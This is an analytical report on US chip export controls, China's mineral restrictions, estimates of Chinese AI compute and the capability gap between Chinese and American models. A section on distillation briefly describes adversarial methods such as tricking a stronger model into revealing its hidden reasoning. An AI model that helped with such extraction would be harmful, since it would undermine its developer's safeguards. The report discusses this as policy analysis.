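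*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) found that listing reduced firms' revenue by 58%, their staff by 33% and their assets by 36% on average, with no significant effect on solvency. The researchers work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. The study covers only the 149 of 1,227 listed firms that had enough data, including at least three years of accounts after listing. It leaves out any firm that collapsed soon after listing, so it can't show that firms usually survive.

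Albertson and colleagues also cite several papers that found more innovation after listing, including higher research intensity, which usually means research spending as a share of revenue. That measure can mislead here because it also rises when revenue falls. If a firm's revenue fell by 58% and its research budget stayed the same, its research intensity would be 2.4 times as high.

The studies' findings differ partly because they examined different restrictions. The 2007 rule limited certain goods, and the firms that had bought them could keep working with Americans on everything else. The Entity List names companies, which can scare away their partners as well as their suppliers. The companies also differed, since most of those on the list already patented far more than the average Chinese firm and so had more to lose from broken partnerships.

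The patent counts aren't quite comparable either. Liu and colleagues include utility patents, which cover smaller improvements, while Cao and colleagues leave them out. But Liu and colleagues still found an increase when they counted only invention patents that the Chinese office later granted.

*Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined patents filed across borders in about 39,000 fields from 2015 to 2020. It found that tensions between the US and China had no significant overall effect but had strong negative effects in a limited number of fields.

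### How far the findings apply to AI chips

None of these studies measures the effects of the controls on AI chips or on the machines that make them. A 49% increase in research may be enough to replace a missing part if several countries already know how to make it. But only ASML has ever sold EUV machines. A Chinese company could file hundreds of patents on EUV and still be unable to print a chip, so patent counts are a much better measure of companies' effort than of how close they are to succeeding.

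The finding about suppliers is the most relevant to chips. Chinese toolmakers and memory companies used to struggle to win customers that could buy better products from abroad, but those customers now have little choice. If Huawei could still buy all the HBM it wanted from Samsung, it would have much less reason to buy from CXMT, which throws away most of what it makes. Cutting off foreign HBM has therefore probably sped up the development of Chinese HBM, while leaving Huawei short of HBM for several years.

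Extra customers help Chinese toolmakers much less in lithography, where they have no EUV machine to sell. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Until then, denial probably deprives China of far more compute than the extra effort adds. The critics could prove right after 2030, but the forecasts and studies don't extend far enough to tell.

### China's limits on mineral exports

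China also controls mineral supplies that other countries depend on. It produced 99% of the world's newly refined gallium in 2025 and leads in germanium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Gallium goes into chips for power supplies and radio equipment, and germanium into optical fibre and infrared lenses. China refines 91% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, and makes 94% of those magnets, according to Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026).

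| Date | What China did |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | Began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium |
| December 2024 | Banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States |
| April 2025 | Restricted exports of seven rare earths |
| October 2025 | Widened the rare-earth restrictions and added battery technology and some industrial diamonds |
| November 2025 | Suspended the December 2024 ban and the October 2025 restrictions for about a year |
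| November 2026 | Extended the suspensions to 27 January 2027 for the ban and 10 January 2027 for the October restrictions |

China's December 2024 export ban was widely seen as retaliation for Washington's new limits on chipmaking machines and HBM. It caused shortages in the United States, and some companies rerouted shipments through other countries, according to Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025). China has since suspended the ban, but VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that exporters still need licences and that China still bans sales to the American military.

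Rare earths gave Beijing more bargaining power than gallium did. In mid-2025 the United States lifted brief restrictions on chip-design software as part of a deal to restart rare-earth shipments, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the return of H20 sales to the same talks. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October 2025, Washington cut tariffs and suspended for a year a rule that would have extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half-owned by listed ones. BIS also went more than a year without adding anyone to the list, which may have been part of the truce.

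These were real concessions, but the main restrictions on chips, including the limits on HBM and chipmaking machines, stayed in place throughout. In November 2026, BIS issued its rule on renting chips abroad days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, saying the rule broke the two leaders' understandings, but on 24 November it extended the suspension of the minerals ban. Beijing seems better able to delay new American controls than to reverse old ones.

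China's hold over minerals also rests on refining, which is easier to copy than an EUV machine. Other countries know how to refine gallium, and some stopped largely because Chinese gallium was cheaper, but new refineries take years to build. In November 2025, Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* judged that no Western project would reach a useful scale within a year. Trump says the United States will catch up in rare earths within ten months, which Freedom Bunker calls overly optimistic.

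Critics of Washington's restrictions object that cutting off a buyer pushes it to innovate, and the same objection applies to Beijing's. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that China's 2010 cuts to rare-earth exports led to new suppliers and more innovation in other countries. Yet China still dominates the market about 15 years later. Cutting off a buyer can make it innovate without making it independent, which is a reason to doubt the critics of both governments' restrictions.

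The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and on 25 November Washington announced plans for a new 20% tariff on Chinese goods. If the truce collapses, China could bring back the ban and the October restrictions, and American companies would run short of these materials long before new refineries opened. That makes every new chip restriction riskier for the United States, including the MATCH Act, which Congress is about to consider.

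## How much computing power China has

The argument that the restrictions have slowed Chinese AI starts with the claim that China has less compute than it would have had without them. Nobody publishes a full count, so researchers have estimated the total from chip sales, smuggling cases and how much AI people in China use. Their estimates for 2026 range from about 3 million to about 6 million H100e, probably around a tenth of the world's compute. The restrictions seem to have reduced China's compute fairly little up to the end of 2025 and much more since.

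### Counting chips by where they came from

In April 2026 ChinaTalk added up the chips that Chinese companies owned or could rent:

| Channel | H100e | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought lawfully | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |
| Chinese-made | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
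| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

The world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. China had access to roughly 14% of that, or 9% excluding rented chips.

About six-sevenths of the lawful purchases came after the October 2022 controls, mostly A800s, H800s and H20s that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. The A100s that China bought before the controls amount to only about 62,000 H100e. The "Chinese-made" row also overstates China's own production, because Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of it and TSMC made many of Huawei's processors.

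The range for the total is too wide. Its ends match the sum of the four low estimates and the sum of the four high ones, which would be right only if ChinaTalk had erred in the same direction on every channel. If the four errors were unrelated, the 90% range would be nearer 2.2 to 4 million.

The figure for rented compute is the weakest. ChinaTalk started from a few known clusters, the most important of which Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, and then multiplied to allow for undiscovered ones. It asked the four big American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would say. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, argues that even a modest share of American cloud compute could be raising China's total by over 60%.

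An engineer in Hangzhou can start a training run in Malaysia and wait for the result, because the delay that matters for training is between chips in the same data centre. ChinaTalk also doubted that Chinese companies could train large models on rented chips, because of the delay in sending data so far. But in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, Jacobs describes a steady shift of such work to Southeast Asia after Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025.

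### Working back from use

The day after that count, ChinaTalk published a second estimate, by a different writer, that started from what people in China do with AI. It runs in four steps:

1. Answering every request from Chinese chatbots, businesses, video generators, surveillance systems and so on takes about 237,000 H100e running constantly.
2. Chips that serve users are busy only about 55% of the time, so companies need about 431,000 H100e to do this work.
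3. Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. A training chip does about 2,336 hours of useful work a year, which is four months at 80% efficiency, so training needs another 128,000 H100e.
4. Those two figures make about 558,000 H100e. If that is only 20% of the chips China has, the full stock is 558,000 ÷ 0.2, or 2.8 million.

The writers compared totals only after finishing, so neither copied the other. But their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems, because the last step divides by 20%, a judgement based on conversations and other people's estimates. The writer's own plausible range was 10% to 30%, which gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million, so almost any believable count of chips would have seemed to agree.

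The method also appears to count some idle time twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of chips doing anything at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes chips waiting between requests and between training runs. The compute working at a given moment is 237,000 H100e for users plus about 34,000 for training (298 million hours spread over the 8,760 hours in a year). Dividing their sum by 20% gives about 1.4 million H100e, half the published total.

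So the demand estimate is better evidence of the minimum computing power China has than of the total. It also helps show where that computing power goes. ChinaTalk estimates that about 300 million casual users need only about 1,000 H100e in total, while Chinese businesses that build AI into their own software need about 50,000.

### Later estimates and a smaller share

The Institute for Progress put China's total at 4.6 million H100e in October 2026, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews. Mint reports that 24% of this was rented and 22% smuggled, or about 1.1 million and 1 million H100e. That leaves about 2.5 million for lawful purchases and Chinese chips. The April count had 460,000 lawfully purchased and 904,000 Chinese-made, and Epoch AI's figures for Huawei imply about 1.1 million more Chinese-made this year. These also add up to about 2.5 million.

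ChinaTalk revised its model in November in *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. It now estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's compute, instead of more than a third. They provide about 1.2 million H100e, a third of the compute usable for training the most advanced models. If 1.2 million is a fifth of the total, the total is about 6 million H100e.

The revision suggests that the April figure for rented chips was too high. Epoch AI's tracking shows that sites in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam whose tenants are probably Chinese added about 700,000 H100e between January and October. Subtracting that from 1.2 million leaves around 500,000 at the start of the year, about half of ChinaTalk's April estimate. That estimate may have included capacity that was still on its way, however.

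China's compute has grown quickly, but more slowly than the world's. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 23 million H100e in 2026. If that is about 60% of all sales, the world will add 38 million and end the year with about 58 million. In October the total would have been nearer 50 million. China's share would then have been about 9% using the Institute for Progress's estimate of its compute, or a little over 10% using ChinaTalk's.

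The Institute forecasts 8.8 million H100e for China in 2027, including 2.8 million rented. That would be only about 5% of the world total if the total keeps growing 3.3-fold a year. The forecast came before the November rule on renting. Rented chips account for about two-fifths of the forecast growth, so strictly enforcing the rule would remove a large part of that growth.

ChinaTalk's model estimates how much that rule delays China's large clusters in reaching a given amount of compute. Each additional tenth of rented compute that the rule actually blocks adds a bit more than a month to the delay by the end of 2028. The main uncertainty is how much the rule will block, since BIS could grant many licences or interpret the exemption for recommender systems broadly.

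### Why the American lead ranges from 3 to 1 to 31 to 1

Published comparisons of American and Chinese computing power differ widely, mostly because they compare different things. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that, as of March 2025, the United States had 75% of the combined performance of about 500 large AI systems and China had 15%. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* compared chip counts, forecasting 14.3 million for the United States and 4.6 million for China. The Institute for Progress estimated how many times more compute the United States would gain than China in 2026 if no American chips reached China, legally or illegally.

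| American lead | What it compares | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | Number of AI chips, weak and strong alike | CSIS |
| 5 to 1 | Large AI systems located in each country, March 2025 | Pilz and colleagues |
| 16 to 1 | Compute for training AI models, 2026 | Institute for Progress |
| 31 to 1 | Compute gained in 2026 with no American chips reaching China | Institute for Progress |

The 4.6 million in CSIS's forecast is a number of chips, while the Institute's 4.6 million is in H100 equivalents (H100e), and the match is a coincidence. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. That ratio makes sense only for training compute, because 16 times 4.6 million H100e is about 74 million, more than the whole world has.

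Pilz and colleagues' 15% is more comparable to ChinaTalk's 9% for chips inside China than to its 14%, because their data sort systems by location. A cluster in Johor that ByteDance uses would count as Malaysian. Compared with the 9%, their figure shows a larger Chinese share at an earlier date, though the data cover only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

China reports its computing power in exaflops, or billions of billions of operations a second. 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026) reports that an official at a state research centre put the country's AI compute at 2,592 exaflops at the end of September. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports a similar forecast for 2026, 2,576.5 exaflops, from IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur. An H100 does about 990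 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the official figure equals about 2.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit arithmetic.

The Institute's total without rented chips is about 3.5 million. The gap of 900,000 is close to the Institute's estimate of smuggled chips, which owners may prefer not to report, but the similarity could easily be chance.

### What the unit leaves out

H100e counts only rated arithmetic speed, so it overstates the usefulness of some chips and understates that of others. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* judges Huawei's 910C slightly worse than an H20 for training, although its rated speed is five times as high. Counting each of China's 650,000 910Cs as an H20 would lower the April total by about 400,000, to 2.4 million. Counting each H20 as an H100, which is a fair measure of its value for inference, would instead add almost 1.3 million to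 the April total, for 4.1 million.

China's compute therefore favors running models over training them much more than the totals suggest. Epoch AI has begun to measure compute for running models separately. Its November report on an Inference Performance Index, listed in *Our latest work*, compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic.

A national total also doesn't show how many companies share the chips. CSIS argues that what matters is whether China can gather enough compute in one place for a single laboratory to match the Americans, and that it could do so while far behind overall. ChinaTalk replies that China would have to concentrate its chips more than any American company does, while its AI companies compete fiercely. Beijing could order them to pool their chips, but it would lose the competition that has produced several good laboratories. Concentrating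 chips would do little to help serve customers, which depends much more on the total.

### What China would have had without the controls

A low share doesn't show that the controls caused it. To estimate their effect, suppose that China had kept buying the share of Nvidia's chips that it had before:

China's compute without controls = its share of Nvidia's chips × all the chips Nvidia has sold + Chinese-made chips

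China supplied 21% of Nvidia's revenue in 2022, as The Wire China reported. Nvidia's chips account for about 60% of the world's compute, so they came to about 12 million H100e at the end of 2025 and should reach 35 million at the end of 2026. Chinese-made chips add about 900,000 at the first date and 2 million at the second. The last row compares the results with China's estimated total from every channel:

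| China's share of Nvidia's chips | End of 2025 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 2.3 million H100e | 6.2 million H100e |
| 21% | 3.4 million H100e | 9.4 million H100e |
| 25% | 3.9 million H100e | 10.8 million H100e |
| Estimated actual total | 2.8 million H100e | About 5 million H100e |

Assuming a 21% share, the controls had cut China's compute by less than a fifth at the end of 2025 and will have cut it by nearly half by the end of 2026. The effect is growing so fast because Nvidia will sell about twice as much compute in 2026 as in all earlier years combined, and very little of it can legally go to China.

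The 21% assumption matters most. It covers everything Nvidia sold in China, including chips for gaming, and it holds only if Chinese companies could have kept up with the spending of the past three years. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites Goldman Sachs projections of about $764 billion of capital spending this year by five American technology companies and $102 billion by four Chinese ones, which puts China's share at 12%. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told a House committee that Chinese AI companies are short of capital as well as compute. But Chinese spending is low partly because of the controls, since companies can't spend money on chips they can't buy. The true share is probably between 12% and 21%.

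The estimate of China's computing power also depends on the world total used. Epoch AI's database put that total at just over 15 million H100e in January, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The 20 million figure came later. On the lower figure, a 21% share would have given China 2.8 million at the end of 2025, no more than ChinaTalk's estimate.

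Accounting for Chinese-made chips could raise or lower the estimate. If Chinese companies could have bought all the Nvidia chips they wanted, they would have bought fewer from Huawei. Excluding Chinese chips altogether lowers the 21% estimate for this year to 7.4 million, still well above 5 million. But without any controls, Chinese designers could also have had TSMC make their chips and bought all the HBM they needed, so they might have produced more.

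The calculation leaves out renting, because companies that can buy chips freely have less reason to rent them abroad. If they had rented 500,000 H100e anyway, the loss would be that much larger.

The estimate also can't separate the effect of Washington's rules from that of Beijing's own limits on American chips, and the H200 shows why.

### The H200s that didn't arrive

After the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to allow sales of the H200 to China, it was reasonable to expect Chinese companies to buy a lot of them. In one detailed forecast, Chinese companies would acquire chips equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s in 2026, not counting any they rented. H200s would make up about 60% of that total and Huawei's chips about 25%.

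Feith (2026), a former Trump administration official, told the Senate Banking Committee that China hadn't received any H200s by April. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that month that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China, according to AI Central. In November, The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) still reported that American conditions made shipments hard to approve and that Beijing was reluctant to buy.

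The forecast also underestimated Huawei, implying about 280,000 H100e where Epoch AI now expects about 880,000. With other Chinese designers included, Chinese-made chips alone should match what the forecast expected from all sources, so its error about the H200 did not make the total too high. The error does show how much China's supply in a given year can depend on decisions in Washington and Beijing that nobody can predict from factory output.

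### What Chinese companies say

Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips a major constraint, according to Feith. He was arguing for tighter controls, but the companies have little obvious reason to admit weakness to customers and investors, though they may hope Beijing will let them import more. American companies also complain of shortages, because packaging and memory have limited chip supply worldwide, so the complaints alone don't show that China is worse off.

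The actions of Chinese companies are more convincing. They have paid well above the normal price for smuggled chips. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that BIS returned the applications without a decision. Those chips would have roughly doubled China's pool of rented computing power.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued that China already has enough compute to build the most advanced AI, because it has cheap electricity and can use many weaker chips in place of a few strong ones. He has an interest in selling chips there, but his point about electricity is fair. ChinaTalk counters that China can't make enough of the weaker chips either. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* finds that the gap between China's demand for compute and its supply is widening.

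The shortage doesn't affect every company equally. Moonshot, the startup behind the Kimi models, and Alibaba rely more than others on overseas data centres, the consultant Paul Triolo says in Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. DeepSeek built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the most recent bans, Jacobs reports, and can still train in China. The November rule on renting could therefore leave Moonshot with much less compute by February while barely affecting DeepSeek.

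## Whether Chinese AI models have been slowed

Most careful measurements in 2026 put the best Chinese AI models four to eight months behind the best American ones. China also has far less compute, and export controls may have widened the gap by contributing to that shortage. But Chinese companies would probably have trailed without any controls, and nobody has worked out how many months the controls added.

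### How far behind the best Chinese models are

The longest-running measurement uses Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score. The index uses a method from school exams to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so a good result counts for more on a hard benchmark than on an easy one. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

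Epoch AI converts the gap in scores between Chinese and American models into months. For each day from 2023 to about the end of 2025, it took the best Chinese model and found when the best American model last scored no higher. The average gap was seven months. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, and never fell below four.

The American government runs its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with American models that were only two months old. The size of the gap depended heavily on the test:

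| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (public) | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing real software bugs (public) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (mostly private) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CAISI's selection) | 71% | 32% |

CAISI's overall scores imply that GPT-5.5 would solve more than nine in ten of the problems that V4 has an even chance of solving. CAISI is in the same department as BIS, which writes the export rules, so it isn't neutral. But it chose its tests before seeing the results, and other researchers have found the same pattern. *How far behind are open models?* compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones on 17 benchmarks. Most of the best open models are Chinese. Open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks, which developers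 can practise for, and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

Stanford's AI Index reports a much smaller gap. According to a digest in Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026, with 1,503 points on a public leaderboard. As with chess ratings, only the difference between two scores is meaningful, so adding 1,000 to every score would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing any result. A 40-point lead means that people comparing two answers would prefer the American model's about 56% of the time. That preference is real but modest, and many everyday questions are too easy to separate good models from the best.

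In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came closer to the US frontier. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) puts K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index. Estimates for DeepSeek V4 also differ. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb) puts it 2.2 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, while CAISI's estimate is eight months.

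The Epoch AI index is the better guide to general ability. Artificial Analysis sets the weight of each test by hand and gives 58% of the weight to short coding problems and agent tasks, which Chinese companies have worked hard on. The Artificial Analysis index may be the better guide to a model's usefulness for ordinary office work.

The gap was wider in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never took full control of the target program in 41 attempts, while the strongest American models did so in about 20. K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten tries, while the strongest American models did so six or seven times.

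The gap seems to have widened since the summer. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro 47 points on the Artificial Analysis index, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, so these scores can't be compared with K3's from July. The article also reports an Epoch AI estimate that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai), was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

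### How the method changes the answer

The same difference in scores can produce very different numbers of months. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points, and reported this as a gap of four months. But Epoch AI also found that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate eight points takes:

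8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

Epoch AI's four-month estimate of the gap between open and closed models rests on a lenient test. Because scores are uncertain, Epoch AI simulated them many times and counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the simulations. Requiring the open model's best-estimate score to be higher raised the gap to six months. Epoch AI also compares the eight-point gap in scores to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. These figures all describe the same eight-point gap, so a difference of two or three months between published estimates may mean nothing.

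The measured gap also depends on the date. Under Epoch AI's rule, K3 would have been about four and a half months behind on the day it came out. By 1 September the gap had grown to nearly six months, although neither side's position had changed, because K3 was still the highest-scoring Chinese model in Epoch AI's data. Headlines usually appear on release day, when the gap is smallest.

Counting months also doesn't show how far ahead the leader is. The usual method measures the time since American models passed the level that Chinese models have now reached, so the gap would stay the same if an American company released a model twice as good tomorrow. scaling01 therefore also estimated how long Chinese models will take to match Mythos Preview, a powerful model that Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April 2026. The estimate was about 11 months from the model's release, more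 than twice the gap measured the usual way.

Release dates also bias the comparison because American companies test models for longer before release, which scaling01 thinks could add another month to the true gap. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says that Chinese companies release on a faster cycle, and that Zhipu has a direct interest in public benchmarks because its scores affect its share price.

### Compute and model quality

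A gap between Chinese and American models doesn't by itself show that the export controls slowed Chinese developers. Defenders of the controls also argue that a developer with less compute builds weaker models, that Chinese developers can't make up the shortage with better methods, stockpiled chips or distillation, and that the controls explain the gap better than money, talent or a later start does.

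The link between compute and quality is looser than it sounds. Epoch AI has estimated how much compute went into training some of the main models, in trillions of trillions of operations:

| Model | Released | Training compute | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 | 140 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | April 2025 | 350 | 139 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 500 | 147 |
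| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 4.2 | 146 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 | 149 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro came within a point of GPT-5 eight months later with about a seventh of the compute, and Kimi K2 Thinking came within a point of Grok 4 four months later with less than a hundredth. The compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, but the differences are too big for that to matter much. A follower can reach a known level of performance with less compute because training methods improve every month and the leader has already shown what is possible.

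A final training run also uses only a small share of a country's chips. At a third of their rated speed, 10,000 H100s could have trained V4 Pro in about five weeks. Chinese companies had access to the equivalent of around 2.8 million H100s at the end of 2025. So a national shortage doesn't stop a well-funded company from training one good model.

Compute matters more before that run, when developers train many smaller test models to learn what works. A developer with a tenth of the chips has to choose its experiments far more carefully. This fits the table, in which Chinese models reach a given level later but cheaply. It also fits what Moonshot reportedly expects if it loses all its overseas compute. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a person with knowledge of the company told Reuters that its usual six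 months between major releases could then become 12 or more, and that capacity inside China couldn't make up the loss.

### DeepSeek as evidence

DeepSeek is the hardest case for the view that the controls have worked. It released V3 in December 2024 and R1, which reasons at length before answering, a month later. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, note that both relied on H800s, the chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the first controls. SemiAnalysis put V3 almost level with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. R1 was closer behind OpenAI's newest models. On Epoch AI's current scores, it beat o1-mini, a small reasoning model OpenAI had released four months before R1, but lost to o1, released five weeks before R1.

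Critics take this as proof that the controls failed, because American officials had tried to keep Chinese companies from training advanced models and one company still did so with the chips it was allowed to have. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of V3's training compute, 2,000 H800s running at a third of their rated speed could have trained the model in about two months. Those 2,000 chips are less than 2% of the H800s that Chinese companies bought.

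Supporters of the export controls reply that DeepSeek used chips almost as good as the H100, which it could get through a loophole that Washington closed in October 2023. They argue that R1 shows what Chinese companies could do with good chips, and that the stricter rule's effect would appear only later, as American companies moved on to newer chips.

The supporters' reading makes a prediction, which is that the gap should have grown after January 2025. Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check:

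| Date | Best Chinese model | Best American model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek R1, 139.7 | o1, 142.7 | 3.0 |
| 31 December 2025 | DeepSeek V3.2, 146.5 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.1 | 8.6 |
| 24 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6, 151.0 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | 10.7 |
| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3, 157.3 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 5.2 |

The gap more than tripled in 15 months, as the supporters would expect, then halved in less than three. Each score could be off by two or three points, but that isn't enough to explain either change.

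K3 is evidence against the view of those who support export controls, unless it also came from a loophole, which it may have. The Business Times reports that Moonshot rents the compute it trains on and prefers overseas providers, which the rules BIS was enforcing at the time didn't stop. But if supporters attribute every Chinese success to a loophole, no success can count against their view. To make it testable, they need to predict what will happen once a particular loophole closes.

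### Efficiency as a substitute

Chinese companies have worked hard to do more with fewer chips. *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (Chan, 2026) lists some of their methods. Most large Chinese models use a mixture of experts, in which each word passes through only part of the model. DeepSeek also reduced how much of a long text its models look back over when producing each word, which saves memory and arithmetic, and Zhipu adopted the method. Moonshot stores some of its models in 4-bit numbers. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese research shifted towards such topics relative to American research after the 2022 controls, though this doesn't show that the controls caused the shift.

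A simple model shows what efficiency can and can't do. Suppose a model's score rises by a fixed amount each time its developer doubles effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training method. Then:

Gap in scores = b × log(ratio of compute × ratio of efficiency)

The constant b is the number of points a given increase adds. If American companies have ten times the compute, Chinese methods must be ten times as efficient to close the gap. If both sides use the same methods, the efficiency ratio is one and the gap stays the same, however good the methods are.

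Chinese companies publish many of their best ideas, and American companies, which mostly keep their own secret, can use them on far more chips. The test prices that CAISI collected also suggest that any Chinese lead in efficiency is modest. For problems that both could solve, DeepSeek V4 cost between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. That is an advantage of about two to one at best, far from ten to one, although prices are only a rough sign of training efficiency because they include profit margins and cover running a model.

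Gupta, Walker and Reddie made the opposite case in *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), before R1 appeared. They showed that Tencent had trained a large model, Hunyuan-Large, on H20s, the chips that Nvidia designed to pass the 2023 test, and concluded that better software had eroded the American advantage. Tencent's feat was greater than they thought, because they put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance when its rated speed is 15% of the H100's. But Hunyuan-Large only matched other open models of the time, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, which were several points behind the best closed ones. Hunyuan-Large shows that Chinese companies can train good models on poor chips, which is easier than keeping up with the leaders.

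Stockpiled chips help only for a while, because the amount of compute that a leading developer needs grows so fast.

### Distillation as a substitute

Distillation may do more to fill the gap, because it lets a Chinese company benefit from American compute without having any chips. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes four methods. A developer can ask a stronger model to write training examples, trick it into revealing its hidden reasoning, use it to clean data, or have it grade the new model's answers during training. Grading is valuable because judging whether a long piece of software works can take nearly as much skill as writing it.

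Anthropic has said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax made over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The researcher Nathan Lambert estimated that these totaled 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. Epoch AI estimates that the worked examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 totaled 6.4 billion tokens. In September 2026 Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges in suspected campaigns, which it attributed to companies including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu.

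Nobody has measured how much distillation has helped Chinese models. CNAS says a proper test would train the same Chinese model twice, once with the copied data and once without it, but outsiders have neither the model nor the data. Indirect evidence is ambiguous. Chinese models do better on science and coding than on abstract puzzles, which could result from distillation or from companies putting their limited compute into skills that customers pay for.

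The accusers have a commercial interest, and Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from changes to the model's design. CNAS argues that competitive companies wouldn't go to this trouble if it didn't help them. That is persuasive, but it doesn't show how much they gain. Chan thinks distillation can improve a model only up to a point and doesn't fully explain Chinese progress.

American companies have since made their models harder to copy, and the reaction suggests that copying mattered. The Business Times reports that Moonshot has turned to distilling Google's and Meta's models because getting data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's has become so difficult. If distillation has been narrowing the gap between Chinese and American models, the chip shortage has slowed Chinese models more than the gap suggests. American companies would also have been undoing part of the export controls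 by using their own chips to run the models being copied, and better security at those companies might slow Chinese models as much as another export rule would.

### Money, talent and a later start

Even if compute explains the gap, the export controls might not have caused it. The gap was widest in the spring of 2024, only about six months after Chinese companies lost the right to buy A800s and H800s. By then OpenAI had been building large language models for years, while most Chinese companies were just starting. The gap shrank to a few months by January 2025, even as the rules grew stricter. A late starter can catch up even while a shortage holds it back, so the controls may still have slowed Chinese companies, but the narrowing shows that something else affected the gap more.

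Any lag in Chinese AI models could plausibly be due to lower spending rather than export controls. Alibaba plans to spend over $53 billion on AI in three years, Chan told Congress, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on facilities and equipment in 2025 alone. But the controls also hold down Chinese spending, so the two causes are hard to separate.

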